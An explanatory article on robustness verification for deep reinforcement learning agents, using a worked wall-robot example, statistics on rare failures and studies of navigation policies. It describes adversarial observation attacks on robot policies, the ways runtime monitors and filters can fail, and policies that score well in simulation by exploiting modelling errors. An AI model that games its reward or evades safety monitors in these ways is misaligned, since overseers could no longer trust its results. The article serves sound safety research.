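# Why deep reinforcement learning agents need robustness verification under environmental uncertainty, and how to state what is verified

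## Reinforcement learning agents and what it means to verify one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent's environment is everything it acts on and receives observations from, which for a robot includes the robot's own body. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to maximize the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network selects the actions. Engineers use this method when good behaviour is easier to score than to program. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists among the method's successes a controller that beat human champions at drone racing.

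Verifying such an agent means establishing that it meets a stated requirement under every condition in a set, or over a probability distribution of conditions with a stated confidence. This is a stronger result than good performance in the cases someone happened to test. Making the difference precise requires a model of the environment and a requirement that the agent could fail to meet.

### The decision process and the return

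The standard model is the Markov decision process, which Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) define in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* as a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

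For a robot driving towards a wall, the state is its distance from the wall and the action is the length of its next move. If the wheels never slip, a 2 m move from 5 m away leads to 3 m with probability 1. If the wheels spin without moving the robot one time in ten, the same action leads to 3 m with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot at 5 m with probability 0.1.

The return is the sum of the rewards over one run. Where runs can go on indefinitely, researchers usually discount later rewards, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … with γ below 1. This keeps the sum finite and gives the agent a reason to reach rewards sooner. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Since the environment may be partly random, the same agent can get different returns on different runs. Training therefore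 aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, weighted by probability.

In a Markov decision process, the agent observes the state directly, which real sensors rarely allow. In the more general model that Murphy describes, the partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives an observation that depends on the hidden state and on random noise. The two models coincide when sensing is complete and noise-free, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, and a simulator can provide such sensing. When sensing is noisy, the ideal agent would keep a probability for every state it might be in and update these probabilities with each observation. Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable", and roboticists commonly use a compact summary of the raw sensor data instead.

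### The policy as a network

An agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. Older methods kept a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, which becomes impractical when there are many states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) puts the number of states needed to model chess at around 10¹²⁰, and most robots have a continuous range of states. A neural network replaces the table with a formula that gives an action for every possible observation, including the great majority that never came up in training.

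The formula is built from simple parts. Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, writes each hidden layer as

z_i = ReLU(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

where z_{i−1} holds the outputs of the previous layer, W_i is a matrix of weights and b_i a vector of constants called biases. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x), which the layer applies to each number separately. The last layer is a weighted sum without the ReLU. If the agent has a finite list of actions, it takes the one with the highest output; if the action is a quantity such as a speed, the output can be the action itself.

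A ReLU unit has two phases. It outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Once the phase of every unit is fixed, the whole network is one linear function, which is easy to reason about. But fifty units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of phases, about a thousand trillion, though many of these may never occur. Much of the work on solvers is on ways to avoid enumerating these combinations.

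Training sets the weights and biases. In policy gradient methods, the agent completes many runs, and after each batch the algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high returns more probable. Training usually takes far more runs than a physical machine could survive or anyone would wait for, so the runs take place in a simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. They warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors, such as an unrealistic contact between two objects. Training can't distinguish these exploits from real skill because its only feedback is the return.

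### Correct in calm conditions, and robust

Suppose the robot is x metres from the wall. Its sensor gives the observation o = x + δ, where the error δ is at most ε in size. On each step, the robot moves 0.5·max(0, o − 1) metres toward the wall. The requirement is that it always stays at least 0.5 m from the wall.

This policy is a ReLU network with a single hidden unit. The unit has weight 1 and bias −1, and the output layer multiplies by 0.5. At readings of 1 m or less, the unit is in its zero phase and the robot stands still. At readings above 1 m, the robot moves half the distance in excess of 1 m. Finding these three numbers doesn't require reinforcement learning, but they let a reader check every result on paper.

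Suppose first that the sensor is perfect, so δ = 0. From 5 m the robot reads 5 and moves 2 m, to 3 m. It then reads 3 and moves 1 m, to 2 m. Each step halves the remaining distance to the one-metre mark, so the next positions are 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 m. After t steps the robot is at 1 + 4/2ᵗ metres. It never crosses the mark, and its distance always exceeds the required minimum by at least half a metre.

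An agent is functionally correct if it meets its stated requirements under nominal conditions, the ones its designer had in mind when everything works. The term comes from software engineering, where it had a stricter sense. Landers and Doryab explain that a program is functionally correct in that sense if it is faithful to the mathematical function it implements, and that this fits neural networks badly. People train a network precisely because they cannot write the function down, so there is nothing to compare the network with. They can, however, write down properties the behaviour should have. Two common types are safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. The half-metre rule is a safety property. A robot that never moved would satisfy it too, so a sensible designer adds a liveness property,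 such as eventually coming within 1.1 m of the wall. The robot does so on the sixth step if it starts 5 m away and has a perfect sensor.

Robustness is a stronger property, which holds only if the agent still meets its requirements, or keeps its performance above a stated level, under every uncertainty in a stated range or distribution. The claim must include that range, because nobody can prove or refute "robust to sensor error" until the size of the error is specified. Sensor error is also only one source of uncertainty. Bacci treats faulty actuators and randomness in the policy itself as separate sources.

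Now let ε be 0.8 m, and suppose the sensor reads 0.8 m too long on every step. Both rows below use the same policy.

| Distance from the wall (m) | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| Sensor reads 0.8 m too long | 5 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The robot reaches the limit exactly on the fourth step and breaks the requirement on the fifth. At 0.5 m from the wall, the sensor reads 1.3 m, so the policy moves the robot another 0.15 m forward, which would be correct if the reading were accurate. The robot cannot recover later because the rule never moves it backward. So this agent is functionally correct but not robust to sensor errors of up to 0.8 m, and the error-free run does not reveal this lack of robustness.

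### Testing, falsification and verification

There are broadly three ways to look for such a failure or rule it out, and they support claims of different strength.

Testing means running the agent under a sample of conditions and recording what happens. An engineer might start the wall robot from a thousand different distances with a working sensor and see no failures. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that networks in general are traditionally checked the same way, by evaluating them at a large collection of input points. They object that the set of possible inputs is effectively infinite, so most of it always remains unchecked.

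Falsification is a deliberate search for a counterexample, an input or run that breaks the requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that search by simulation, without access to the system's internals. A common approach is to define a score that measures how close a run comes to violating the requirement, then use an optimiser to vary the disturbances and lower the score. For the wall robot, the score could be the smallest distance reached minus 0.5 m, so that a negative score means a violation. Over five steps from 5 m, it is 0.625 with a perfect sensor and −0.15 with readings 0.8 m too long. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a variant that looks for the most likely failure by subtracting from the score a term proportional to the probability of the disturbances. This directs the search towards failures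 that engineers should expect to meet.

One bad run is enough to refute a claim about all runs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes falsification, which searches for such a run, from formal verification, which aims at a proof that covers all executions. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but it doesn't guarantee correctness when it finds none.

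For a network on its own, Liu and colleagues define the verification problem as checking whether, for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For an agent, the statement often has to cover the closed loop, in which the policy and environment run together and each action changes the next observation. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be robust at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors accumulate over a long run.

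The wall robot with a perfect sensor is simple enough to verify by hand. If x is at least 1, the next distance is x − 0.5(x − 1) = (x + 1)/2, which is again at least 1. If x lies between 0.5 and 1, the robot stays where it is. The robot therefore never comes closer than 0.5 m, from any starting distance of 0.5 m or more and for any number of steps. This proof covers infinitely many runs, which testing cannot do. It assumes δ = 0 throughout, so the run in the table that breaks the half-metre requirement does not contradict it. For the same reason, this proof of functional correctness does not establish robustness. A guarantee under sensor error requires a proof of a statement that includes the error.

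When a guarantee for every condition is out of reach, or false because of some very rare event, the claim can be about a distribution of conditions. For example, an engineer might claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in a hundred breaks the requirement. The evidence may well come from sampled runs, which makes the work much like testing. However many runs there are, they count as verification only if the engineer states the distribution, draws the runs independently from it rather than from convenient conditions, and calculates the bound that the results support.

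A verification method is sound if it never reports a requirement as proved when the requirement is false. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict and every violation it reports is real. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound, but several give up completeness for speed by computing with a set somewhat larger than the true set of outputs. Suppose a robot's true closest approach is 0.6 m, but a method that rounds outwards at each step can only establish that it is at least 0.45 m. The half-metre requirement holds, but the method cannot prove it. It should therefore return "unknown", which is a sign of neither danger nor safety.

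Practitioners treat a false proof as much worse than a missing one, and they score their annual contest accordingly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct verdict earned 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong verdict lost 150. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers checked by running the network on that input. Reported violations are therefore easier to check than reported proofs. Unless another tool finds a counterexample, a user who accepts a proof is relying on the soundness of the method and of the code that implements it.

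## Why good test scores do not settle the matter

With a working sensor, the wall robot would pass any number of tests. With a sensor that reads 0.8 m too long, it breaks its requirement on the fifth step. One could blame the tests and ask for better ones, and sometimes that is the right answer. There are four arguments that it is often not enough:

- Training rewards the average result and not every requirement.
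- A small change in the input can flip a network's action.
- The agent's own actions lead it to states that the tests did not cover.
- Rare failures need more test runs than anyone carries out.

Each of these can hold without the others, and they are not equally strong.

### Training rewards the average

*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical reward for a navigation robot: plus 1 for reaching the target, minus 1 for a collision, and small amounts for progress on the way. Ignoring the small amounts, a robot that always arrives averages 1 point per run, and a robot that collides once in a thousand runs and otherwise arrives averages 0.998. Eliminating those collisions would add almost nothing to the return that training maximizes, and a test report that gives only the average return would hardly distinguish the two robots.

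A larger penalty for failure can make the average return reflect the requirement, but that average is impractical to measure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. Any car that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles then has a negative expected return. But the recorded return looks perfect until the first crash, so the company would need an enormous number of test miles to estimate the expected return.

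Another fix is safe reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a separate cost for each breach of a rule and maximizes the expected return while keeping the expected cost within a set limit. The limit applies only to the average, so a policy can meet it and still break the rule. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, trained a small robot car with a 5 percent limit on speeding. The finished policy met that limit while speeding in 4.2 percent of its steps, or about one step in 24.

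Return and safety can even move in opposite directions. In the same study, as attacks on a simulated drone's observations grew stronger, its average number of safety violations rose from 8.68 to 256 per 300-step episode, while its return rose from 829 to 964. An engineer who watched only the return would have thought the drone was improving. Agents can also break safety limits after their training has converged. In a 2026 study of cart-pole and quadrotor control, converged agents did so in 2.55 to 47.62 percent of the scenarios in the standard region.

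However, this argument shows only that a high return is poor evidence that an agent meets its requirements. A tester can address this by counting violations directly, which is easy in a simulator and which any serious test campaign should do.

### A small input change can flip the action

Where a network's two highest outputs are nearly equal, a tiny change in the input can reverse their order, and with it the choice of action. To find such a change, an attacker can use the fast gradient sign method, which Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, write as

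x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL)

Here x is the true input, L measures how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each number in the input to increase L. The attack moves each number by ε in that direction. According to *RoAd-RL* (2026), Huang and colleagues were the first to show systematically that this attack works on reinforcement learning policies, and they showed it for agents trained with three standard algorithms.

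Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects on the output mostly cancel. Suppose an output is the sum of 130 inputs. Raising every input by ε raises the output by 130ε, but raising or lowering each input by ε at random typically moves the output by about √130 · ε, or 11ε. For small input changes, real networks behave much like weighted sums.

Fan and colleagues measured this gap on their robot car, whose policy receives 128 numbers that summarize the camera image, plus speed and turning rate. Their attacker never saw the policy's weights or queried the policy. Instead, it trained substitute models on recordings of safe driving and used them to compute the perturbations. The car left the track in 17 of 19 attacked segments, compared with 0 of 5 with random noise of the same size and 0 of 20 with no perturbation. When Fan and colleagues doubled the perturbation size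 and let the attacker use the policy's own gradients, the car left the track in 9 of 9 segments, compared with 0 of 9 with random noise.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) reports the same contrast for surgical robots. Attacks cut the average success rate by 63 to 67 percent, depending on the type of policy, while random noise had little effect. The policies learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, which suggests that neural networks in general have this weakness. Testers who try only random sensor noise may therefore find no problems and still know very little about the worst error within the same bound.

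Bounds on how much each pixel can change also leave out some harmful changes to an image. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that act on images. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw the scene realistically but change its meaning, for example by removing the pedestrians from a crosswalk. In the Atari game Freeway, one defended agent scored 29.0 under a conventional attack that changed each pixel by up to 15 of 255 brightness levels, but only 10.6 under the new attack. In a driving simulator, where an undisturbed agent scored 40.3, none of the six agents tested, five of them defended, scored above 20.8 when the attack ran on every step. Sun and colleagues gave their attacker the policy, the defences and the true state at every step, so these scores reflect a worst case,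 not a likely event.

Combinations of disturbances also matter. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes 2024 work by Shi and colleagues on state-of-the-art walking controllers for four-legged robots. Small disturbances spread across the commands, observations and external forces made the controllers fail where attacks through a single channel had not. Tests that vary one thing at a time would miss these failures. More training does not by itself make an agent robust. In a military version of the strategy game StarCraft II, Dabholkar and colleagues found that partly trained agents seemed to resist perturbed observations better than fully trained ones.

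Sensors fail by accident, whereas an attack can use gradients to choose harmful errors. Whether this difference matters depends on the claim. If the claim covers every error up to ε, a single bad error refutes it, whatever the source. If the claim covers only independent random noise, the danger is smaller than attacks suggest, and the robot car's clean record under noise is evidence for the claim. Many real errors are accidental but not independent. A miscalibrated sensor, like the one on the wall robot, errs in the same direction on every step, so its errors do not cancel over time.

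### The agent's actions decide what it meets next

Unlike a program that labels photographs, an agent influences which inputs it receives next. Marzari and colleagues give this as a reason why checking the response to single inputs is not enough, since the policy's success depends on the distribution of states it shapes.

If the wall robot starts at 5 m with a perfect sensor, it never comes closer than 1 m to the wall, so even a thousand such runs would not test the policy at 0.8 m. But if the sensor reads 0.8 m too long for three steps and then recovers, the robot ends up 0.8 m from the wall. It must then act correctly at a distance that no test covered, even though its sensor is accurate again. The hand-written rule happens to keep the robot still there, but a trained network might not, because its training may never have covered that distance.

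*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) tests this on vision-language-action policies, which map camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions. It notes that the usual measurements stop when the disturbance does. The researchers let an adversarial patch in the image, or a comparable harmless disturbance, act on a simulated robot for a while. Then they restore the simulator to the state the robot had reached, remove the disturbance, and let the same policy continue with the same number of steps left. Any remaining difference in success comes from the state, not from the image. In the surgical robots, one type of policy reached such a state through small errors that accumulated over many smooth-looking movements, until the needle was in a position where it could snap.

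Tests that run whole episodes include this feedback, so the argument does not apply to them as long as test conditions match the conditions of use. It is an objection to two common shortcuts: scoring a network on a fixed set of recorded observations, and assuming that an agent that did well in calm conditions will recover after a disturbance.

### Rare failures need too many tests

Suppose that an agent fails in a fraction q of runs and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is larger than some limit p, this chance is below (1 − p)ⁿ. So the tester chooses n large enough that

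(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

An agent that fails more often than p then has at most a probability δ of getting through all n runs. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

After enough runs without a failure, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most p. For p = δ = 0.01, this requires 459 runs.

| Failure rate at most | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
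|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | about 460 million |

Raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes about one and a half times as many runs, while lowering the limit on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many. Uesato and colleagues say their imaginary car company would need at least 100 million test miles. By the formula, driving that far without a crash would give only 63 percent confidence that the car crashes less than once in 100 million miles.

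The result holds only for the conditions that the tester sampled. If the wall robot completes 459 clean runs from random distances with a working sensor, its engineer can say with 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of such runs break the requirement. But if the sensor always reads 0.8 m too long, every run from 5 m that lasts long enough breaks it. The formula also assumes that the policy stays the same, so any retraining resets the count to zero. It applies only when every run is clean, so after one failure the tester needs a different calculation and more runs to support the same limit.

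Corsi and colleagues found unsafe inputs for agents that had no failures in testing. They trained 25 agents for a grid game in which the agent must not step onto an obstacle, and ran each one for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 moves, without a collision. By the formula, 500 clean episodes support a failure rate of at most 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is a weaker assurance than most readers would take from "no collisions in 120,000 moves". The researchers then used a verification tool that splits the range of possible inputs into small boxes and bounds the network's output on each. It found unsafe inputs for all the agents, covering on average between 0.05 and 0.09 percent of the input range. When episodes started near those inputs, 1.1 to 2.1 percent of them ended in a collision.

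In a harder navigation task, the collision rate rose from 1 or 2 percent in ordinary tests to between 17 and 23 percent when agents started near their own unsafe inputs. When Corsi and colleagues started four of the agents near the unsafe inputs of a fifth, trained in the same way, the rate stayed between 1 and 3 percent. Hard cases collected from one agent are therefore a poor test for another. In the grid game, the unsafe regions moved even between snapshots of the same agent taken late in training, which is a good reason to repeat verification after retraining.

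#### Searching for the failure instead of waiting for it

The 2018 study by Uesato and colleagues is still a useful measure of how much testing a directed search can save. They studied two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if it fell. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after training for about 300,000. A tester who samples episodes at random needs about 330,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent needed for training.

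The method uses the fact that early versions of an agent fail much more often than the final one. A second network learns from the training records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The tester then draws many starting conditions, which takes almost no compute, and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, this search found a failure in 5 episodes instead of 1,000 for the car and in 33 instead of 110,000 for the humanoid. Across the agents tested, it reduced the number of episodes by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. The humanoid search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

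The same predictor can help estimate how often the agent fails. The tester runs risky starting conditions more often than they naturally occur, then gives each failure a correspondingly smaller weight so the estimate stays correct on average. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 percent confidence. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, but 36 never failed under random testing, so those 36 could not be ranked by their scores. Using the estimate based on the predictor, they selected a version that was more than three times as reliable.

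These experiments involved no attacker, and all the starting conditions came from the distribution on which the agents had trained. However, the method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. In later work, *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) extends the search by collecting terrains on which two-legged and four-legged robots fail in different ways, because engineers learn little from finding the same type of failure repeatedly.

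### 780 navigation policies that looked equally good

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) gives the most direct comparison of test scores with proofs. The robot, a Turtlebot 3, has to reach a target without a map. Its policy, a network with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units, receives nine numbers: seven distances from laser sensors spaced 30° apart, and the direction and distance of the target. At each step, the policy moves the robot 5 cm forward, turns it 30° left or turns it 30° right.

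The researchers trained policies with three algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO. They ran each algorithm from 52 random starting points and saved five policies from each run at different stages, for a total of 260 per algorithm and 780 overall. They kept only policies that reached the target in at least 96 percent of training episodes. The scores gave no reason to prefer one policy to another.

Next they wrote down six requirements. Three concern collisions. If the sensor pointing straight ahead, or the one just to its left or right, shows an obstacle closer than 18.5 cm while all the other sensors show free space, the robot must not move forward. The other three concern loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever, either by alternating right and left, by making twelve turns to the left, or by making twelve turns to the right. The robot turns by exactly the angle between two sensors,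 so each turn shifts the readings by one place and adds only one new reading. This let them describe several steps in a row without a map. The policy has no randomness or memory, so a robot that returns to the same readings after such a sequence will repeat it forever.

A solver called Marabou then searched for violations, with a 12-hour limit for each question. The table gives the number of policies, out of 260, for which it found one.

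| Requirement | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Obstacle ahead, slightly left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Obstacle ahead, slightly right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| No alternating turns forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| No endless left turns | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| No endless right turns | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 failed at least one collision requirement and 778 failed at least one of the six requirements overall. The other two were both trained with PPO. One of them still moves towards an obstacle straight ahead when it is only slightly more than 0.42 m away, while the other never does so at less than 0.88 m. The solver ran out of time on 9.6 percent of the 4,680 questions, and all of these timeouts were on questions about twelve-turn loops, so the counts in the last two rows are minimums.

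Training longer did not reliably help. In 21 cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO, a requirement about twelve-turn loops held at one stage of training and failed at a later one.

Amir and colleagues also searched for collisions with a gradient attack, a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. It found 1,421 violations, while the solver had found 2,126. The attack also missed more violations for some algorithms than for others, which is arguably worse than the number it missed. The solver found nearly the same number for DDQN (765) and Reinforce (761), but the attack found 405 and 671, so someone who relied on it would have picked DDQN as clearly safer.

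When the researchers ran flawed policies on the physical robot, the collisions and loops predicted by the solver occurred. They give no counts for these trials, so the results show that the violations can happen on a real robot, but not how often they would happen in use.

The main caution about the 752 is that a violation means some combination of readings leads to a collision, and a real room may never produce that combination. The researchers reply that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles. That is a fair reply for a robot meant to work anywhere, but less so for one that stays in a single warehouse. Reinforce and PPO learn probabilities for each action, but the solver treated these policies as if they had no randomness, so their violations may happen but are not certain to. On the other hand, the study counted a violation only if the wrong action won by a set margin,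 so a policy that passed could still break the requirement by less than that.

All of these violations can occur without a faulty sensor or an attacker. The policies violate functional correctness even though they reached their target at least 96 times out of 100. A requirement that also covered sensor errors would be stricter, so every policy that failed here would fail it too.

### What sceptics propose instead

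Some engineers prefer to address the problem in training, by varying friction, masses, delays and sensor noise between simulator runs. They hope that the real world will then look to the agent like one more variation. This practice, called domain randomisation, does help, and the telesurgery study suggests noise in the training data as one reason its policies withstood random perturbations. But training still optimises average performance, only over a wider set of conditions, and does not require the agent to perform well in each one.

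Defence experiments by Fan and colleagues show that an agent can do much better under random noise and still fail often under attack. When a simulated car had to circle inside a boundary, training with random noise or with attacks reduced violations under random noise from 48 per episode to between 0.1 and 15. Under their own attack, the agent trained with random noise still had 71.9 violations per episode, compared with 96.8 for an agent without such training. On a drone task it did worse than the undefended agent, with 259 violations against 66, but this increase is weak evidence because each setting had only one trained agent. A different defence, which penalizes the network during training if small input changes alter its output much, brought the car's violations down to 0.8 in its best version. Such defences also lowered the return in calm conditions, from 1,137 to 553 on the drone task.

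Stronger training is therefore worthwhile, but it does not prove that the resulting agent is robust. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training against attacks takes a great deal of computation, and that networks with state-of-the-art defences may still be defeated by more sophisticated attacks. A randomised simulator also helps with verification because it comes with an explicit distribution of conditions, which the tester needs to draw 459 fresh runs and state what they are evidence for.

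There is a better case for a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks each action before the robot carries it out and, if necessary, replaces it with a safe one. If the wall robot has a second distance sensor accurate to 0.1 m, and the monitor blocks every move that would bring the robot closer than 0.6 m by that sensor, then the true distance after any permitted move is at least 0.5 m. This one-line proof holds for every policy, including a network with a billion weights.

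The monitor works because it has its own sensor. If it shares the policy's faulty sensor, it fails along with the policy. At a true distance of 0.5 m, the shared sensor reads 1.3 m, the policy commands a move of 0.15 m, and the monitor calculates a remaining distance of 1.15 m and allows the move. The proof also assumes that the robot can stop instantly. For a car or a drone, the proof would have to show that the backup controller can still recover from every state in which it may have to take over. *Beyond Patch Removal* warns that detecting the disturbance may not be sufficient if the monitor steps in only after the policy has reached a state that is hard to recover from.

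A collision monitor also does not help a robot that turns on the spot forever. Amir and colleagues note that such guards are good at preventing unwanted actions but sometimes less suited to specifying the right ones. Filters can also fail. One of the driving controllers that Fan and colleagues attacked had a speed filter after the network, but the attack raised the number of speeding steps per episode from 0.01 to 11.93. Marzari and colleagues conclude that control-theoretic safety certificates, which modify or reject unsafe actions at runtime, shift the burden of verification rather than remove it. This is often worthwhile, because a simple monitor is much easier to verify than a network. Marzari and colleagues add that shields with guarantees have so far worked mainly in small, discrete problems.

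The remaining objection, that proofs only cover toy systems, is largely right. The Turtlebot policies have 32 hidden units, and the researchers had shrunk them from an earlier design with four times as many. Even so, questions about twelve steps took hours, and solvers slow down steeply as networks grow. We should not expect a proof over all camera images for a vision-language-action policy.

Small networks can be practical. The reduced Turtlebot policies performed about as well as the larger ones and drove a real robot. Corsi and colleagues found that small networks can also be safer. Among agents with similar scores, unsafe inputs covered 1.7 percent of the range for the smallest navigation networks and 4.6 percent for the largest. When the network has to be large, the engineer can still put a provable monitor around it or make a statistical claim about it. The statistical claim requires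 the same 459 clean runs for a network with 32 hidden units as for one with a billion weights, because the formula does not include network size.

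## Listing the uncertainties and putting bounds on them

Proofs and statistical claims both cover only the uncertainties that the engineer wrote down. Listing "sensor error up to 0.8 m" is enough to expose the wall robot's failure on its fifth step, but it doesn't prompt anyone to check what happens when the wheels slip, the floor slopes or a reading arrives late.

Bacci's thesis treats sensor noise, actuator faults and randomness in the policy separately, with a verification method for each. It models sensor error as an unknown number, within fixed limits, added to each observation. In one task, a cruise-control agent sees its own speed and its distance from the car ahead, and must never hit that car. With perfect readings, the method proved 20 of 22 trained agents safe for an unlimited time. When both readings could be off by up to 0.05 (5 cm for the distance), it proved only five safe.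 Verification was limited to 300 seconds per agent, so some of the other 17 may be safe too.

Bacci models actuator faults by listing what the machine may do in response to each command and how likely each response is. A command can fail and do nothing, or it can stick and run twice. In experiments on two balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a pole on a cart, commands stuck with probability 0.2. Bacci computed upper bounds on the probability of failure within only seven steps, because longer runs took too long to analyse. For most of the cart's starting states the bound was close to zero, but for a few it reached 0.33.

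Some policies choose their actions at random, for instance to stay unpredictable to an opponent. For such a policy in the cruise-control task, Bacci's upper bound on the probability of failure was 0.031 with one setting of the method and 0.53 with another. Much of a bound can therefore come from the method's rounding rather than the agent's behavior.

Bacci analysed the three sources of uncertainty one at a time, since combining them would have taken too much computation. The thesis also assumes that the engineer knows the physics exactly and that readings arrive on time. In the cruise-control task, the car ahead always drives at 28 metres per second, so none of the proofs covers the case where it brakes.

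### Round the control loop

A fuller list follows the signal from the sensor to the policy, on to the motors and back to the sensor. Extending Bacci's equations gives every source a place:

o_t = O(s_{t−k}) + d_t

a_t ~ π(o_t)

s_{t+1} = E_θ(s_t, ã_t) + c_t

Here O(s) is what a perfect sensor would report in state s, k is the delay in steps, and d_t is the sensor error. The policy π selects the action a_t, possibly at random, and the machine carries out ã_t, which may differ from a_t. E_θ gives the next state according to physical parameters θ, such as mass and friction, and c_t is any outside push. Each run starts from a state in the set S₀.

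| Source | Example | Place in the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise, bias, dropout | Every reading is 0.8 m too long | d_t |
| State estimation error | A wheel counter misses a skid | d_t, often growing during the run |
| Delay | The robot acts on its previous reading | k |
| Actuator error | The wheels spin without moving the robot | Difference between a_t and ã_t |
| Physical parameters | The robot carries a heavier load | θ |
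| Outside disturbances | The floor slopes towards the wall | c_t |
| Starting conditions | The robot starts 0.6 m from the wall | S₀ |
| Other agents | A person steps in front of the robot | Extra parts of s_t, with their own rule |
| Attackers | Someone shines a laser into the sensor | Any of the above, chosen to do harm |
| Policy randomness | The network picks between two moves by chance | π |

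Researchers classify disturbances differently. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of more than 60 simulated test tasks, sorts them by whether they alter the observation, the action or the environment. Under that scheme, a slipping wheel would count as an action error. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) treats noise added after the policy's decision as a change in the environment. Either choice works if the slip appears on the list exactly once. Both papers also include changes to the reward, which matter while an agent is learning. The table leaves these out because a finished policy doesn't receive the reward.

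**Sensing.** Noise, bias and dropout need separate entries because they cause different failures. With dropout, the outcome depends on what the policy receives in place of the missing reading. If the wall robot is 3 m away and the software fills the gap with a zero, the robot stands still. If the software instead uses the sensor's maximum range, say 10 m, the robot tries to move 4.5 m and hits the wall. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that real sensor noise varies with the state and persists from one step to the next, so a policy trained on simple Gaussian noise may fail under it.

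Many policies act on estimates rather than raw sensor readings. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), walking robots typically train with the true joint angles, speeds and body position, which the real machine can only estimate by filtering signals from several sensors. The filters add their own errors, including slow drift. If the wall robot had no distance sensor and counted wheel turns instead, each metre driven might add as much as 2 cm of error. No fixed ε would then hold for a run of unlimited length, so the bound would have to grow with the distance driven.

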